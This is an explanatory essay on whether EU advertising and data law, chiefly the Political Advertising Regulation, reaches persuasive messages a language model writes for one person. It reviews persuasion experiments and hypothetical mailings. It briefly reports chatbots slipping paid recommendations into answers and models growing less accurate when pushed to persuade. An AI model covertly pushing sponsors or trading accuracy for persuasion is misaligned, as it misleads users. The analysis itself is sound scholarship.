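# Whether ad-targeting law reaches persuasion that a language model writes for one person

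## How advertising law regulates targeting, and what a language model changes

Targeted advertising means showing an advertisement to some people and not to others because of what the advertiser, or the service that carries the advertisement, knows about them. The European Union regulates it mainly through three laws. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs the use of data about people. The *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, sets duties for online intermediaries such as social networks, including some duties that concern advertisements. *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), or the Political Advertising Regulation, adds stricter rules for political messages. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

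The advertising rules in these laws fit campaigns in which people write the advertisement beforehand and software selects who sees it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can also do the writing. It can produce an individually generated message, which is a persuasive text for one person that nobody else need see, or it can persuade someone during a conversation that they started. A rule about audience selection (deciding who receives an advertisement) does not automatically cover message composition (deciding what the advertisement says to a given recipient).

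### The data behind an advertisement

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This can include the number in a cookie that an advertising company uses to recognise a particular browser, even if no name is attached. Profiling is automated processing of such data to evaluate a person or predict something about them, such as using a week of visits to property websites to predict that someone is about to move house.

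Some personal data, called special category data, gets extra protection. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is special category data?* lists data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, data on health, sex life and sexual orientation, and genetic and some biometric data. A party's membership list qualifies because it reveals political opinions. Under recital 79 of the Political Advertising Regulation, a company that uses only ordinary browsing data to sort people by presumed political belief is also profiling with special category data, even if the guess is wrong.

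Contextual advertising selects advertisements based on the page, query or conversation they appear beside, not on a stored profile. For example, it might place an advertisement for running shoes next to an article on marathon training. In *Regulation of Online Advertising*, an expert report for the German federation of consumer organisations, von Grafenstein and Herbort (2024) point out that some contextual systems still use identifiers for individual people. They count those systems as a very weak form of personalised advertising.

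The EU is still negotiating what counts as "personal data", and none of the proposed changes is law yet. The Commission has proposed that information should not count as personal for a company that cannot itself identify the person. The EU's data-protection authorities objected in February 2026 that this would narrow the law too far, as the National Law Review reports in *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026). The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Digital Rulebook* (2026), that position keeps the present definition and adds an article on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name. The privacy organisation noyb reads the same text as a narrowing that would regularly put tracking numbers and IP addresses outside the GDPR, as The Paypers reports in *EU Council backs GDPR change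 on AI data use*. Both accounts can be right, because a new article can narrow what a definition covers without changing its wording.

### An ordinary campaign, step by step

A party standing in a city election might have three finished advertisements, about rents, buses and childcare, and want tenants to see the one about rents.

Advertising companies track people from site to site and build profiles of them, often long before a campaign begins. They also use cohorts, which are groups of people who share statistical traits. In an example from von Grafenstein and Herbort, statistics suggest that well-paid men between 20 and 40 in one Berlin neighbourhood like latte macchiato, so a man who fits that description sees the matching advertisements even though no one has recorded what he drinks. Companies can sort people very finely. In 2023 journalists found a list of more than 650,000 audience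 categories from Xandr, an advertising company that Microsoft owns, including "DE - Demography - Conservative Retiree".

Consent rules cover this step, but they are awkward to apply because only the website a person is visiting can ask for consent, while a long chain of other companies may depend on the answer. To solve this, the industry uses a common technical standard that passes the person's choice from the cookie banner down the chain.

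Next, the party picks its audience. An advertiser on Meta's services can choose people by age, gender, education, interests or online behaviour, as Duivenvoorde and Goanta describe in *The regulation of digital advertising under the DSA* (2023). It can also exclude people, or ask for a "lookalike" audience of users who resemble its existing customers. The DSA bans online platforms from targeting minors with personalised advertising and from targeting anyone by sensitive data, as the law firm Kennedy van der Laan notes in *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Political Advertising Regulation sets stricter conditions for online political advertising. It permits targeting with personal data only if the organisation responsible collected the data directly from the person and the person gave explicit, separate consent to its use for political advertising.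 Even then, the targeting may not involve profiling with special-category data.

Ad delivery is automatic. While a news page loads in a tenant's browser, a platform acting for the publisher puts the ad space up for auction by sending out a bid request. The request usually describes the visitor as well as the space, with cookie and user numbers, device type, postal code, behaviour on the site, and year of birth, gender or income where the publisher knows them. A platform acting for the party compares this description with the party's chosen audience and bids more for a closer match. The highest bid wins and a server places the advertisement on the page, all within about a tenth of a second. Big technology companies can run the whole process on their own systems.

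The software may also optimise the advertisement's delivery, using data about people to increase its circulation or visibility. If a political party asks to reach tenants, the system may end up showing the advertisement mainly to tenants who tend to click. According to Recital 6 of the Political Advertising Regulation, the effect can differ from what the sponsor intended. When such optimisation uses personal data, the regulation applies the same conditions to it as to targeting.

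The tenant should then see a label. Article 26 of the DSA requires online platforms to mark each advertisement as an advertisement and to identify the person or company behind it. A political advertisement must also carry its sponsor's name, the election it concerns and, if it was targeted, a statement saying so. A fuller notice gives the amounts spent and the source of the money.

Finally, Article 39 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to keep their advertisements in a public, searchable archive until a year after each one last appeared. For political advertisements, the period is seven years. A journalist who owns a house and has no children can therefore still read all three of the party's advertisements side by side.

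Recital 52 of the Political Advertising Regulation treats selecting content, selecting targeting criteria, supplying data and delivering the advertisement as tasks that different companies may control. The specific duties attach mostly to data, selection, delivery and disclosure. They hardly depend on how the party arrived at its wording, and Article 2(2) expressly provides that the Regulation does not affect the content of political advertisements.

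### When a model writes the message

If the same party uses a language model, it no longer needs its agency to write three advertisements weeks in advance. It supplies a brief instead, perhaps its manifesto, a tone of voice and a list of claims to avoid. When a voter opens the page, the model writes an advertisement from the brief and whatever data the system holds about that voter.

When a language model writes for a political party, a voter can receive the text before anyone at the party has read it. There may also be no fixed text to review later, because the same model can word things differently when given the same brief again. Software that tests ten headlines and keeps the most successful is a milder case, because people wrote all ten and a reviewer can read them.

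With a language model, the party can address every voter in the city and vary what each message says. Tenants read about rents and parents read about childcare, all under the same party name. The result for tenants is much the same as before, since they get the message about rents and not the others. But the party has tailored only the content of the messages, so it has not selected anyone in the ordinary sense.

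A lawyer could argue that each text a language model writes for one person is a separate advertisement, and that sending it only to that person would be the narrowest form of audience selection. Whether the targeting rules apply therefore depends largely on whether "the advertisement" means the individual text or the message the texts share. The Political Advertising Regulation's definitions of targeting and ad delivery concern whom an advertisement reaches and do not mention its wording, although recital 6 says that targeting usually comes "with tailored content".

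A language model can also change where the data comes from. A user who tells a chatbot that their landlord has just raised the rent reveals both a useful fact and the right moment to use it, so the advertiser needs no tracking, data broker or stored profile. An advertisement matched to that conversation is contextual by the usual definition. But whereas an article on marathon training is the same for every reader, the user writes half of the conversation and may mention a diagnosis or a political opinion. Contextual advertising in a chatbot can therefore involve personal data, including special-category data, even when the system retains nothing afterwards.

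### Outgoing messages, sponsored cards and persuasive answers

A model can enter the business of persuasion in three places, and the legal difficulties differ from one to the next.

The use of a language model that most resembles an ordinary campaign is sending each person a different message. The sponsor starts the contact, by email, in a social media feed or on a web page, and the model varies the text. Such a campaign has a sponsor and usually a budget, and each recipient gets a message that could carry a label. For the reason just given, it is uncertain whether it involves selection.

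A sponsored card is a labelled advertisement that appears beneath a chatbot's answer and separate from it. The user starts the contact by asking the chatbot something. The card itself may be conventional, with fixed text that thousands of people see, in which case the conversation determines only which card appears. Such a card fits the familiar idea of an advertisement, but it is less certain whether a chatbot is the kind of service that the advertising duties apply to.

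Persuasion inside a chatbot's answer is harder to fit into any of the rules. For example, a user might ask which pushchair to buy, and the reply might recommend the model whose maker pays the chatbot company. The recommendation is part of the answer's text, so a label would have to cover the whole answer or pick out a sentence in it. A proposed EU law on consumer protection online, the Digital Fairness Act, addresses a related problem. The law firm William Fry explains in *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) that, under the Commission's text of 11 November 2026, a shopping agent whose provider receives payment for proposing a contract would have to disclose this and obtain the consumer's confirmation. That clause concerns software that can conclude contracts for its user, so an answer that only gives advice would seem to fall outside it.

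### Five questions for any case

Whether a particular law reaches a particular message depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Is there an advertisement? Many duties presuppose payment, or at least a sponsor. *Regulating Political Advertising in the EU*, an article in the journal *eucrim*, criticises the resulting gap: a politician who posts on a personal account without paying for distribution escapes the transparency duties, however many people the platform's algorithm reaches. A chatbot's political answer for which nobody has paid raises a similar problem.

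2. Does anyone select an audience? If every voter receives something, the answer may depend on whether each text counts as a separate advertisement.

3. Does the system use personal data? A model that writes from the topic of a web page may use none. One that writes from a purchase history certainly does, and a live conversation can fall on either side. The targeting limits for political advertising apply only where personal data comes in.

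4. Does the law cover this provider? The DSA's labelling duty falls on online platforms, which are services that store their users' information and spread it to the public. A chatbot that replies to one person at a time does not obviously do that. The Digital Fairness Act would extend the DSA's bans on targeting by profiling of minors or by sensitive data to all traders, according to the law firm Jones Day, in *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), but the proposal still has to pass through the legislative process. It would widen the circle of companies under those bans without settling what counts as targeting.

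5. Can anyone record the message? Technically a company can log every text that its model writes. Publishing the log is another matter, because Article 39 of the DSA forbids personal data about recipients in the public repository. A message that mentions the reader's street and last month's rent increase could not go in as it stands. If the company deletes those details, the archive loses the tailoring that an outside researcher would most want to examine.

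## Experiments on how much personal tailoring adds to persuasion

The consent rules in the Political Advertising Regulation depend on personal data, so they limit persuasion most if messages work because the writer knows something about the reader. Researchers have published tests of this with language models since 2024, usually by giving a model facts about some participants but not others. The models' messages generally shifted opinions. How much the personal facts added is less clear, but the estimate from the largest experiment is less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

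### The first tests

The earliest results favoured tailoring. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had two language models, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, rewrite real political advertisements from Facebook. Each advertisement had one version for people high in openness to experience, who seek out new things, and one for people low in it, who prefer the familiar. About 800 British participants per model then rated how persuasive they found the advertisements on a five-point scale. Ratings rose slightly when ChatGPT's advertisements more closely matched the reader's personality, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance with GPT-3.

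The same researchers simulated 100,000 readers and estimated that a perfect match, in place of a typical mismatch, would lift 2,490 of them past the midpoint of the scale. That figure counts people who rate an advertisement as persuasive, some of whom may not have changed their minds. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) also found, across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, that messages ChatGPT matched to a reader's psychological profile had more influence than unmatched ones.

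A few months later, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured opinions directly in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. GPT-4 wrote 200-word arguments for 8,587 Americans while they took the survey, each on one of four political issues, such as sanctions on China. For most participants, the prompt contained between one and nine true facts about them, such as age, occupation or party. For others it contained false facts or none, and a control group read no argument. Compared with the control group, generic arguments moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points, correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The gap between generic and correctly tailored arguments could easily be due to chance (P = 0.226). Giving the model more facts did not reliably make its arguments more persuasive.

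One possible reason is that GPT-4 misrepresented or stereotyped the views of, say, older Democrats. Teeny and Matz, who co-wrote the ChatGPT study, warned against treating the result as proof that tailoring fails. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, as they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on immigration and school teaching, with about 1,800 people in each. Generic messages, tailored messages and two kinds of six-turn conversation all moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect differences of two points or more, so they might have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring.

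### A debate with an informed opponent

The most quotable result in favour of tailoring comes from live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave each of 900 participants a proposition, such as whether students must wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after a debate of about ten minutes.

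The odds of greater agreement with the opponent's side were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with the six facts than when it was a human without them. Leaving ties aside, the informed model was therefore more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time (1.812 divided by 2.812).

But that comparison changes both the opponent and the data. For targeting law, the useful comparison is between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The article originally reported this difference as statistically significant, with P = 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected the value to 0.07 because they had made a calculation error (*Author Correction*). The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit and with a very large one. Each version of GPT-4 took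 part in only 150 debates, too few to narrow the range.

### Personal data compared with other ways to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had far more participants. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

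The team personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to put the participant's starting opinion, and their written reasons for it, into the model's instructions. Another was to train the model on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts. In the last version, a second model used the same kinds of data to choose, from a batch of possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that participant. On average personalisation added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point. Other changes to the model or the format added more:

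| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data about the participant | 0.43 |
| Using a model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.29 |
| Letting a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
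| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size. They differ in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

The models made more factual claims under all the successful changes. Each extra claim was associated with a rise of about 0.30 points, whether or not the claim was correct. Accuracy often fell at the same time. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

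The figure of 0.43 points is an average shift on a scale, so it does not mean that 430 of every 100,000 readers were converted. Across 100,000 readers it adds up to 43,000 points, and that total could be distributed in different ways. Every reader might move by 0.43 points, which would probably change no votes. Or 4,300 people might move by ten points, or 860 by fifty, which is far enough to turn opposition into support.

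### Models without personal data against campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 participants in two experiments. None of the models received a profile of the participant. The researchers recorded whether each participant supported a policy, so the results can be converted into a number of people persuaded.

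In the first experiment, some participants watched a campaign video of up to a minute in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition. Others discussed the same policy with one of four models. Compared with people who watched an unrelated video, support was 13.5 percentage points higher after the campaign video and 20.3 points higher after a conversation. None of that 6.8-point difference came from stored personal data.

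However, the models may have done better partly because they had more time. A typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, much more argument than fits into a one-minute video. The researchers also measured support immediately afterwards. The models did better on a second issue, the minimum wage, too, but a technical fault had left the human video blank, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect from an earlier study.

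Their second experiment, which used newer models and had no human comparison, casts some doubt on the idea that factual claims explain most of the effect. Telling the models to argue with information made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 more persuasive, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 points to 11.0. Researchers therefore do not yet agree on what makes these models persuasive, though the models can clearly persuade without a profile.

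### Tailored advertisements and donation appeals

Advertisers usually want to make money rather than change political opinions. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 400 people to compare advertisements that a language model and human experts had written for people with particular personality traits, such as high openness. Participants chose the model's advertisements 51.1% of the time, a statistical tie. In a second experiment, with 800 participants, the advertisements used broad appeals such as expert authority or popularity, and participants chose the model's 59.1% of the time.

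These results suggest that a model outperforms human copywriters because it is better at persuasion in general. They do not show how much tailoring adds, because the first experiment compared only tailored advertisements. The second experiment also tested advertisements with images, so its percentage is not strictly comparable with the first.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, came closer to testing tailoring with money at stake, although each participant received only a ten-cent bonus. After reading a short post for each of six cancer charities, participants could keep the bonus or divide it among the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some suited the participant's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and some suited a very different person.

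In the first experiment, with 658 participants, matched posts raised no more money than generic ones, and mismatched posts raised less. For the second, with 642 participants, the researchers reused the model's posts and hired new human writers, who addressed people like themselves. A matched post received 13.7% of the bonus on average and a generic post 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. These averages combine human and model posts. Participants rated the model's matched and generic posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

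### Why the results seem to clash

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings on personalisation conflicting, and *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) also describes them as mixed. Some of the conflict disappears when the studies' comparisons are set side by side.

The openness experiments compared advertisements matched to a person's personality with advertisements that suited a different personality. A mismatch can itself make a message less persuasive. In the GPT-4 experiment of 2024, arguments built on false facts about the reader moved opinions only half as far as generic ones, and mismatched charity posts lost donations. The gap between matched and mismatched messages is therefore partly due to the harm done by the mismatch. A generic message is the better baseline, because a campaign that cannot get personal data would normally send one to everyone.

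The format may also matter. In the debates, Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. It could not present many facts in that space, so choosing the right argument for the person may have counted for more. Participants also had to defend an assigned side, and most kinds of debate strengthened their agreement with it. In the large British experiment, people discussed their own opinions and the models could write at length. If personal data helped more in the debates, which the confidence interval leaves uncertain, these differences might explain why.

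Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models the participant's own written reasons and found that tailoring added less than a point. This result counts against another possible explanation, that age, sex and party are too crude to be useful because two people of the same age and party can oppose a housing plan for different reasons.

There is little evidence yet on tailoring that uses personal data built up over a longer period. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a language model on five consecutive days. Some versions of the model used summaries of earlier conversations or of a long personal survey. Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how useful, competent or close to them participants found the model, although personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The model gave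 advice and had no position to argue for, so this is only indirect evidence about persuasion.

A model can also tailor its arguments to what a user says in the conversation, even without a stored profile. Someone who opposes a housing plan because of traffic will probably say so, and the model can answer that objection. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, models with and without personal data could both do this, so the 0.43 points measure only the gain from information supplied separately and exclude the effect of answering the person's own doubts.

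Some of that value presumably contributes to conversation's advantage of 2.94 to 3.60 points over a written message. More time and more facts presumably contribute too, and nobody has separated these effects. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation.

Most of these results are consistent with a small average benefit from personal data. The smaller experiments on opinions could not have detected a half-point benefit, and the debate experiment does not rule one out. The benefit could still be much larger for particular people, or with kinds of data that nobody has tested.

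### Persuasion outside the laboratory

All of this evidence comes from study participants, who were usually paid. The British participants could have stopped after two turns and still received their fee, yet they averaged seven, so the conversations seem to have held their interest. It is unclear whether voters would spend nine minutes of their free time arguing with a party's chatbot. Nature Asia (2025), summarising a related study of chatbots and elections, notes that its participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effect might differ in real politics.

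It is also uncertain how long the effects last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained. That is a lot for a conversation of a few minutes, but no rival campaign countered the message in the survey.

The experiments are even less informative about paid persuasion. Someone who asks a chatbot for help choosing a pushchair may not expect a sales pitch. The researchers also did not measure ordinary purchases over weeks or months, as an advertiser could. A company that records which replies lead to sales might train a model on those records and find a use for personal data that a one-off survey would miss. Separate experiments on hidden sponsorship in chatbot answers are closer to the commercial setting, but they mainly test whether users notice the sponsorship.

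These experiments assigned messages at random to make the comparison fair, so they also leave out audience selection, which matters for targeting law. Personal data could be very valuable for choosing who receives a message even if it adds almost nothing when used to write one.

### What follows for consent rules

The average persuasive conversation in the British experiment moved opinion by 9.4 points, and personal data accounted for about 0.43 of those points. If these figures carry over to a real election, a party whose voters all refused consent could run the same chatbot without profiles and lose roughly a twentieth of its effect. The consent rules would then not cover most of the persuasion. Treating the live conversation as personal data would widen their reach, but a party could still use a model to send every voter the same well-argued text.

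If the true benefit lies near the top of the range in the debate experiment, personal data would more than double the odds of moving someone towards the model's side. Consent rules would then address the source of the model's advantage, because refusing consent would remove it. A label alone might not. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a paper from January 2025, reports that warnings did not eliminate the advantage of advertisements matched to people's openness.

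The present evidence is closer to the low estimate of how much tailoring adds, at least for the text of a message. The Political Advertising Regulation's consent rules protect privacy, restrict audience selection, and make it harder for a party to use what it knows about people to promise them different things. But they only weakly limit how persuasive a model can be, because the changes that worked best were in training, instructions and format, which the rules do not cover. A party could instruct its model to make as many factual claims as possible without needing any further consent, though this would make the model somewhat less accurate.

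## The EU political advertising regulation and messages written for one voter

*Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), the European Union's Political Advertising Regulation, sets consent rules in Article 18 and adds duties to keep records and give explanations in Article 19. Both articles apply only when someone uses a "targeting technique" or an "ad-delivery technique", so whether they cover a message that a language model writes for one voter depends on how Article 3 defines those two terms.

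### What counts as targeting

Article 3(11) defines a targeting technique as one that uses personal data to direct an advertisement "only to a specific person or group of persons" or to exclude certain people.

Article 3(3) defines a political advertisement as an instance of political advertising, which roughly means preparing or spreading a political message, usually for payment or as part of a campaign. A campaign is a series of linked advertisements with common preparation, sponsorship or funding. The regulation does not specify how much two texts must differ to count as separate advertisements, which causes most of the uncertainty about generated messages.

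Excluding people counts as targeting, just as selecting them does. After the 2024 European elections, a Belgian newspaper and a group of researchers found that the far-right party Vlaams Belang had systematically kept its advertisements from people interested in African countries or Turkish football clubs, according to van Drunen's *What the Political Advertising Regulation Can Do for Researchers (and Vice Versa)*.

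The choice must also be based on personal data. A party that puts up posters about rents in a district full of tenants has picked an audience without processing anyone's personal data.

Articles 18 and 19 cover only online political advertising. The consultation draft of the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) confirms that they apply even to a party that does all the work itself, without an agency or a platform. Email seems to count as online, because Article 18(3) makes an exception for newsletters, and that exception would have little purpose if email didn't count.

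### Four mailings to 100,000 people

Suppose that 100,000 people subscribe to a party's email newsletter. On the sign-up form they gave their age, their district and whether they rent or own their home. The party could write to them in four ways:

- In a *selective mailing*, it sends one text about rents to 10,000 subscribers who rent, and nothing to the others.
- In a *uniform mailing*, it sends the same text to all 100,000.
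- In a *tailored mailing*, a language model writes a different text for each subscriber from that person's age, district and housing.
- In a *random mailing*, the model writes 100,000 different texts without any information about the subscribers, and software deals them out by chance.

The selective mailing counts as targeting under any interpretation, because the party uses personal data to send an advertisement to some people and keep it from others.

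Even a uniform mailing could count as targeting, because the party processes subscribers' email addresses to reach a specific group. But Article 18(3) exempts what parties and other non-profit bodies send to their members, former members and subscribers, as long as they use only subscription data that those people provided and do not process personal data to select further among them. An ordinary newsletter therefore needs no extra consent under Article 18.

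Lawyers could read the tailored mailing in two ways. On a wide reading, each text is a separate advertisement. The party used one person's data to address it to that person alone, so the mailing is 100,000 targeted advertisements. On a narrow reading, the advertisement is the party's appeal for votes, however it is worded. Every subscriber receives that appeal, so the party has not singled out or excluded anyone and has only varied the wording.

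The random mailing also sends each reader a unique text, but the text doesn't depend on anything about the reader, and the party uses the email address only for delivery. If using an address for delivery were enough, every email would be a targeted advertisement.

| Mailing | Wide reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Selective: one text to 10,000 tenants | Targeting | Targeting |
| Uniform: one text to all 100,000 | Exempt as a newsletter | Exempt as a newsletter |
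| Tailored: a text for each person, from their data | Targeting, 100,000 times over | Probably no targeting, because only the composition varies |
| Random: a text for each person, without their data | No targeting | No targeting |

### What the party would need for the tailored mailing

If the wide reading is right, the party has to satisfy Article 18(1) before the model writes to anyone.

The party must have collected the data from the subscribers themselves. Data from the sign-up form meets that condition, but data from a broker, or from a model that searches the web for a subscriber's name and reads their posts, does not. Under recital 80, people do not consent to the use of their information merely by making it public. Inferences are harder to classify. Recital 74 distinguishes data that people supply from data that someone observes or infers about them. If the model infers from a woman's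 age and district that she worries about burglary, the party collected her age and district from her, but not the inference.

The subscribers must also have explicitly consented to the use of their data for political advertising, separately from any other purpose. Signing up for a newsletter would hardly be enough. If 30,000 of the 100,000 agreed, the party could send them tailored texts and send the rest the ordinary newsletter. Under Article 18(4), the party may not ask for consent from people who have already signalled a refusal by automated means, such as a browser setting, unless circumstances have changed substantially. If the request comes with an online service, people who refuse must get an equivalent way to use the service without political advertising.

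Even with consent, the technique must not involve profiling with special-category data. The GDPR has exceptions that sometimes allow the use of such data, but recital 77 says nobody can rely on them here. This could rule out the information a party would most like to use, because a record of the petitions someone has signed or the meetings they have attended can easily reveal their political opinions.

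Whether someone rents or owns reveals little by itself. But if the party tells the model to find the argument most likely to win over this reader, the model may in effect estimate the reader's politics from age, district and housing together. Under recital 79, the label on a category does not matter if the processing reveals sensitive information. A language model need not produce any label, so both an authority and the party would struggle to prove whether it had made such an estimate. It would be safer to give the model one neutral fact, such as the district, and tell it to write about local matters.

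Recital 78 also suggests that advertising services could offer only options that combine at most five categories of data. Pasting a subscriber's whole record into the model's instructions would be hard to reconcile with that suggestion, even if each item in the record were lawful on its own.

Article 18(2) contains a separate ban that applies even with consent. Nobody may use these techniques with a person's data if they know with reasonable certainty that the person is at least one year below the voting age. Where the voting age is 18, that means anyone aged 16 or younger. The party does not have to collect extra data to find out people's ages, but in the example the form asked for age, so the party knows which subscribers to leave out of the tailored mailing.

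### Records and explanations

Article 19 requires the organisation that controls the data to publish a policy on how it uses targeting and ad-delivery techniques, and to keep that policy for seven years after last using them. It must also record the mechanisms and parameters it used. Once a year it must assess the risks to fundamental rights and publish the results.

Each recipient must also get an explanation with the advertisement. For the tailored mailing, the party would have to tell a tenant which categories of data it used, what it hoped to achieve, why it chose its targeting parameters and what part an AI system played in targeting or delivery. It would also have to give the dissemination period, the number of recipients and a link for withdrawing consent.

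Some of these items are a poor fit for a text written for one person. For each of 100,000 such texts, the "specific groups of recipients targeted" would be a group of one, and the number of recipients would also be one. The drafters presumably had larger audiences in mind, which counts a little against the wide reading, although a duty can still apply to an unusual case that it fits awkwardly.

Article 19 also does not require anyone to keep the 100,000 texts. Under Article 20, journalists, vetted researchers, election observers, civil society organisations and rival parties can ask for the information that Article 19 does require. They would learn that the party gave a model people's age and district, and perhaps what it instructed the model to do with them. Van Drunen notes that targeted advertisements are usually visible only to their recipients, so researchers have had to rely on volunteers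 who donate their data or on the cooperation of platforms. One volunteer can show what all 10,000 recipients of a conventional targeted advertisement saw, but a volunteer who received the tailored mailing can show only their own copy.

Data-protection authorities monitor compliance with Articles 18 and 19 and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher maximum, the greater of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Breaches of Article 18 in the last month before an election count as particularly serious. A party that relied on the narrow reading would therefore risk a large fine if that reading turned out to be wrong.

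### The case for the wide reading

The definition favours the wide reading. It includes advertisements for "a specific person", so the legislators expected that an advertisement could be aimed at one person. And if a campaign is a series of linked advertisements, then 100,000 different texts from one party look like a campaign of 100,000 advertisements. Article 12 mentions an "earlier version" of an advertisement, which shows that one advertisement can have more than one version, but it concerns an advertisement that someone republishes after a suspension and is little guide to versions sent to different people at the same time.

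A mailing with fewer texts supports the same conclusion. Suppose the party has ten finished texts and uses its data to decide which 10,000 subscribers receive each one. Every subscriber receives a text, but each text goes only to a specific group, so the subscribers who read about childcare never see the text about rents. This clearly fits Article 3(11), and so would 1,000 texts for groups of 100. It would be odd if the mailing no longer counted as targeting once the party had 100,000 texts for groups of one, because that is when it tailors most precisely.

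Article 3(11) concerns to whom the party addresses an advertisement, and it does not require the text to exist before the party chooses the addressee. This answers a possible defence of the narrow reading, which is that someone has to assign the ten finished texts to people, whereas the model has no text to assign until it writes one.

The wide reading needs a limit, because otherwise a newsletter sent to 100,000 people would count as 100,000 separate advertisements just for greeting each reader by name. A court could require the versions to differ in substance, such as by making a different argument or promise, but the regulation provides no test for this.

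Article 18(3), the newsletter exception, is the strongest support for the wide reading. A party loses the exception if it processes personal data "to target or otherwise further select the recipients and the messages they receive". The legislators evidently considered a party that sends different messages to different subscribers, and did not want the exception to cover it.

This may bring the tailored mailing within Article 18 even if all 100,000 texts count as a single advertisement. A mailing to a list of subscribers arguably meets the definition of targeting, because only the people on the list receive it and the party uses their addresses. The exception normally exempts such a mailing from Article 18. If the party then uses age and housing to choose what each subscriber reads, it loses the exception, and the conditions of Article 18(1) apply to the whole mailing.

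That argument has several weak points. The exception's wording is "the recipients *and* the messages", so a party that varies only the messages could claim to meet just half of the description. It could also claim that a model that writes a message has not "selected" one. Both replies are rather literal, and they would let a party do with generated text what it plainly could not do with ten finished texts. A stronger objection is that the legislators may have written the exception only to reassure parties, without meaning that every mailing list is a form of targeting. The argument also helps only with mailings, because a party website that generates a text for whoever visits has no list of recipients.

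The purpose of the law also supports the wide reading. Van Drunen traces it to the Cambridge Analytica affair of 2018, which raised the fear that campaigns could tailor advertisements to voters' personalities. Recital 74 describes campaigns that sort voters by their characteristics or vulnerabilities and approach them when they are sensitive to a certain kind of message. It also says that this fragments public debate. *Mapping Compliance* (2025), a paper on political content under EU election rules, similarly says that when targeted groups receive different AI content, their pictures of political reality can diverge. The tailored mailing could have that effect on all 100,000 subscribers, even though every one of them receives a message.

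### The case for the narrow reading

The drafting history is part of the case for the narrow reading. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (25 November 2021) had a single definition of "targeting or amplification techniques". The definition covered techniques to address "a tailored political advertisement only to a specific person or group of persons", as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)731* (2024). Recital 5 used the same phrase, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)731*.

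The final version splits this into two definitions, adds the exclusion of people from an ad's audience, and ties both techniques to personal data. It also drops the word "tailored", so a reader could conclude that the legislators decided not to regulate tailoring.

The deletion more probably widened the definition. Under the proposal, a technique for choosing an audience counted as targeting only if the advertisement was tailored. A party that sent one general text to 10,000 selected people might have argued that its text was not tailored to anyone. Without the word "tailored", that argument fails. Tailoring is no longer necessary for targeting, but the change leaves open whether writing a separate text for each person is enough to count as targeting.

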